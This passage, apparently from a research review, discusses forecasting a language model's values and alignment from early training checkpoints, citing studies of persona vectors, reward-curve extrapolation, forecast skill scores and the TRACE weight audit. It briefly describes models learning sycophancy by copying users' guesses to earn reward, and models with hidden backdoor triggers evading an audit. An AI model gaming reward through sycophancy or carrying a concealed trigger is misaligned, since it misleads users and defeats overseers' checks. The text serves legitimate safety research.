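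This approach requires the vector to keep its meaning during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. It took vectors for four traits from checkpoints throughout the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B and added them to the activations of the finished assistant. Vectors from early in pretraining still produced the intended traits, although these vectors continued to change before stabilising. A trait can still change when its vector is stable. For example, fine-tuning can move a model a long way along a sycophancy vector that was present from the beginning.

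Persona vectors also cover only the traits that someone has thought to look for. Chen and colleagues describe a more general method by Mengru Wang and others. It averages the starting model's internal representations of the candidate data, then adds that average to the model's internal activity while it answers test questions. The changed answers serve as a preview of how the fine-tuned model would respond. Both methods need access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial systems.

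### Extending an early reward curve

Forecasters who can watch the start of a run have a record to extend. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for models learning to solve mathematics problems. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that reach the correct answer, on 1,000 problems left out of training. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

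$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is the pass rate after an amount of computation $C$, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to reach half of the total gain. The exponent $B$, which is unrelated to the spillover score, sets how steeply the curve rises.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, excluding the unstable early part, closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A second test, on a larger model, extended a curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

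The curve can also correct an error that persistence would produce when comparing training methods. In an invented example, two methods both start at 0.20 with $B = 1$. The fast one has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 0.60 and takes 3,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain.

| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
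| 2,000 | 0.400 | 0.360 |
| 10,000 | 0.473 | 0.508 |
| 50,000 | 0.494 | 0.577 |
| 100,000 | 0.497 | 0.588 |

A developer who kept whichever method was ahead at 2,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one. But by 50,000 GPU-hours, the slow method has only 0.011 left to gain over the rest of the run, so a forecast of no further change would also be nearly right. Accurately extrapolating the curve late in a run is therefore weaker evidence of forecasting ability than doing so while the curve is still climbing.

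### Forecasts scored against persistence

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, made persistence the standard for 682 real training runs. The forecaster sees the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicts the loss or reward at eight later points. Its skill score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{forecast error}}{\text{persistence error}},$$

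with the ratio averaged geometrically over runs. If persistence is wrong by 0.10 on average and a forecast by 0.057, the skill is 0.43. A negative score means that persistence was better.

Smooth loss curves were fairly easy to predict. On pretraining and supervised fine-tuning runs together, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the best method that only fits curves. Reinforcement-learning runs were harder to predict. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.43 on these, while the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison reached 0.13. Without the description and code, Claude Opus 5 fell to 0.33.

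When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three similar runs, its error in forecasting loss curves fell by 39%. The runs came from different sets of experiments, so the model wasn't just copying a near-duplicate's result. This suggests that, at least for loss, finished runs contain information that the beginning of the current run does not.

A description of a training run can also include changes that come too late to affect the early loss curve. Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of small models that differed only in a code change that took effect after the first 20% of training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which model would finish with the lower loss in all 36 pairs, while picking the model that was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. Forecasting a model's values might similarly require knowing what data the developer plans to introduce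 later.

Predicting breakdowns was much less successful. At a point 2% of the planned training before a run failed, the best language models ranked failing runs as riskier than healthy ones about 73% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught only 41% of the failures. These were failures of training, not of alignment, but they show how little warning an ordinary training curve can give of a sudden change.

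### Why a reward forecast is not a forecast of values

Reinforcement learning is designed to increase reward, so there is good reason to expect reward to rise towards a ceiling. A value the model acquires may be a side effect of that process. In experiments by Soubki and colleagues, copying a user's guess that was right 90% of the time earned 90% of the possible reward, nearly as much as a model could earn by learning arithmetic. Two runs could have similar reward curves even if only one was making the model sycophantic.

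Forecasting loss has the same limitation. Yang and Park's pretrained models had nearly equal losses but generalised very differently after fine-tuning.

Values are also harder to measure precisely. Each point on Khatri and colleagues' curve averages 16,000 attempts, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein's alignment test used 720 completions per checkpoint. An S-shaped curve also moves in only one direction, but under Im and Li's equations, a model can get worse at a preference before it gets better.

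A different kind of extrapolation could avoid some of these problems by predicting the model's outputs instead of a single score. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the scores that two checkpoints give to each possible next word fragment and extends the change in a straight line:

$$l_{t'} = l_{t_0} + \frac{t'-t_0}{t_1-t_0}\,(l_{t_1}-l_{t_0}).$$

If a word fragment's score rises from 2.0 at step 100 to 2.6 at step 200, the forecast for step 400 is 3.8. These forecast scores can be used to generate answers, so a developer could test them with the same questions about values used for any other model.

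In mathematics and programming tests, the extrapolated model averaged 46.7% and the model from ordinary training 44.8%. A forecast should match the real run, so the higher score is an error here, even though it would be welcome to anyone who wants a more capable model. Similar averages also don't show how often the two models gave the same answer. To use this method to forecast values, researchers would have to compare the extrapolated model's answers with the finished model's, question by question.

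### Alignment forecasts from partly trained models

The alarm that Nghiem and colleagues built for misalignment during SFT gave a median warning of zero steps. However, all five of its false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, and none came from the 12 runs that stayed safe throughout, so some of those alarms may have been early rather than wrong. Five cases are too few to establish this, and Nghiem and colleagues didn't train the alarm to predict how a run would end.

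Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, examine the weights instead of the model's activity or answers. Their audit, TRACE, starts with the difference $\Delta W$ between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its starting model. It compares this with the average changes from two groups of reference runs. One group learned to comply with harmful requests, and the other learned to refuse them or to do harmless tasks. TRACE finds the combination of the two averages closest to the observed change,

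$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N},$$

where $\mu_C$ is the average harmful change, $\mu_N$ the average harmless one, and neither coefficient can be negative. With $\gamma_C = 0.3$ and $\gamma_N = 0.9$, the score $s_H$ is 0.25. This measures similarity to the harmful runs and doesn't mean that a quarter of the training data was harmful.

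Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the correlation between the score and the actual share of harmful training examples was between 0.986 and 0.992. The score also distinguished models that had learned to comply with harmful requests from models that had learned to refuse the same requests, so it wasn't just detecting the subject of the prompts. However, it depends on having the right references. For models with a hidden trigger that produced toxic answers, the original version did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.232, but adding examples of such models to the references raised the AUROC to 0.721.

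TRACE can score partly trained models. Bao and colleagues applied it at steps 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 of training, and runs on harmful data consistently had higher scores than the others. Across these checkpoints, the score's correlation with how often attacks produced harmful answers was between 0.72 and 0.93, depending on the model. But training on harmful data raises both the score and the rate of harmful answers, and longer training on it can raise both further. After accounting for the type of data and the stage of training, the correlations were 0.52, 0.31, 0.30 and −0.18.

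For those results, Bao and colleagues compared each checkpoint's weights with that checkpoint's behaviour. They did not test whether, among runs on the same data, a high score at step 10 predicts a more harmful model at step 200. Without that test, TRACE is an audit of what a model has learned so far. An audit is valuable to someone who downloads a model without knowing its training data, but less useful to the developer running the fine-tuning, who usually has the data already.

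Chen and colleagues list forecasting from early checkpoints as future work, and no published study appears to have tested how accurately such forecasts predict a model's final values. To extend their benchmark for this purpose, researchers could save checkpoints after 10%, 20% and 50% of each fine-tuning run, repeat every run with several seeds, and ask forecasters to predict the final rate of each failure mode. They could then compare two simple forecasts, the checkpoint's current rate and the final rate from another seed. The checkpoint's rate should be the better forecast if path dependence is high, and the other seed's rate if it is low.
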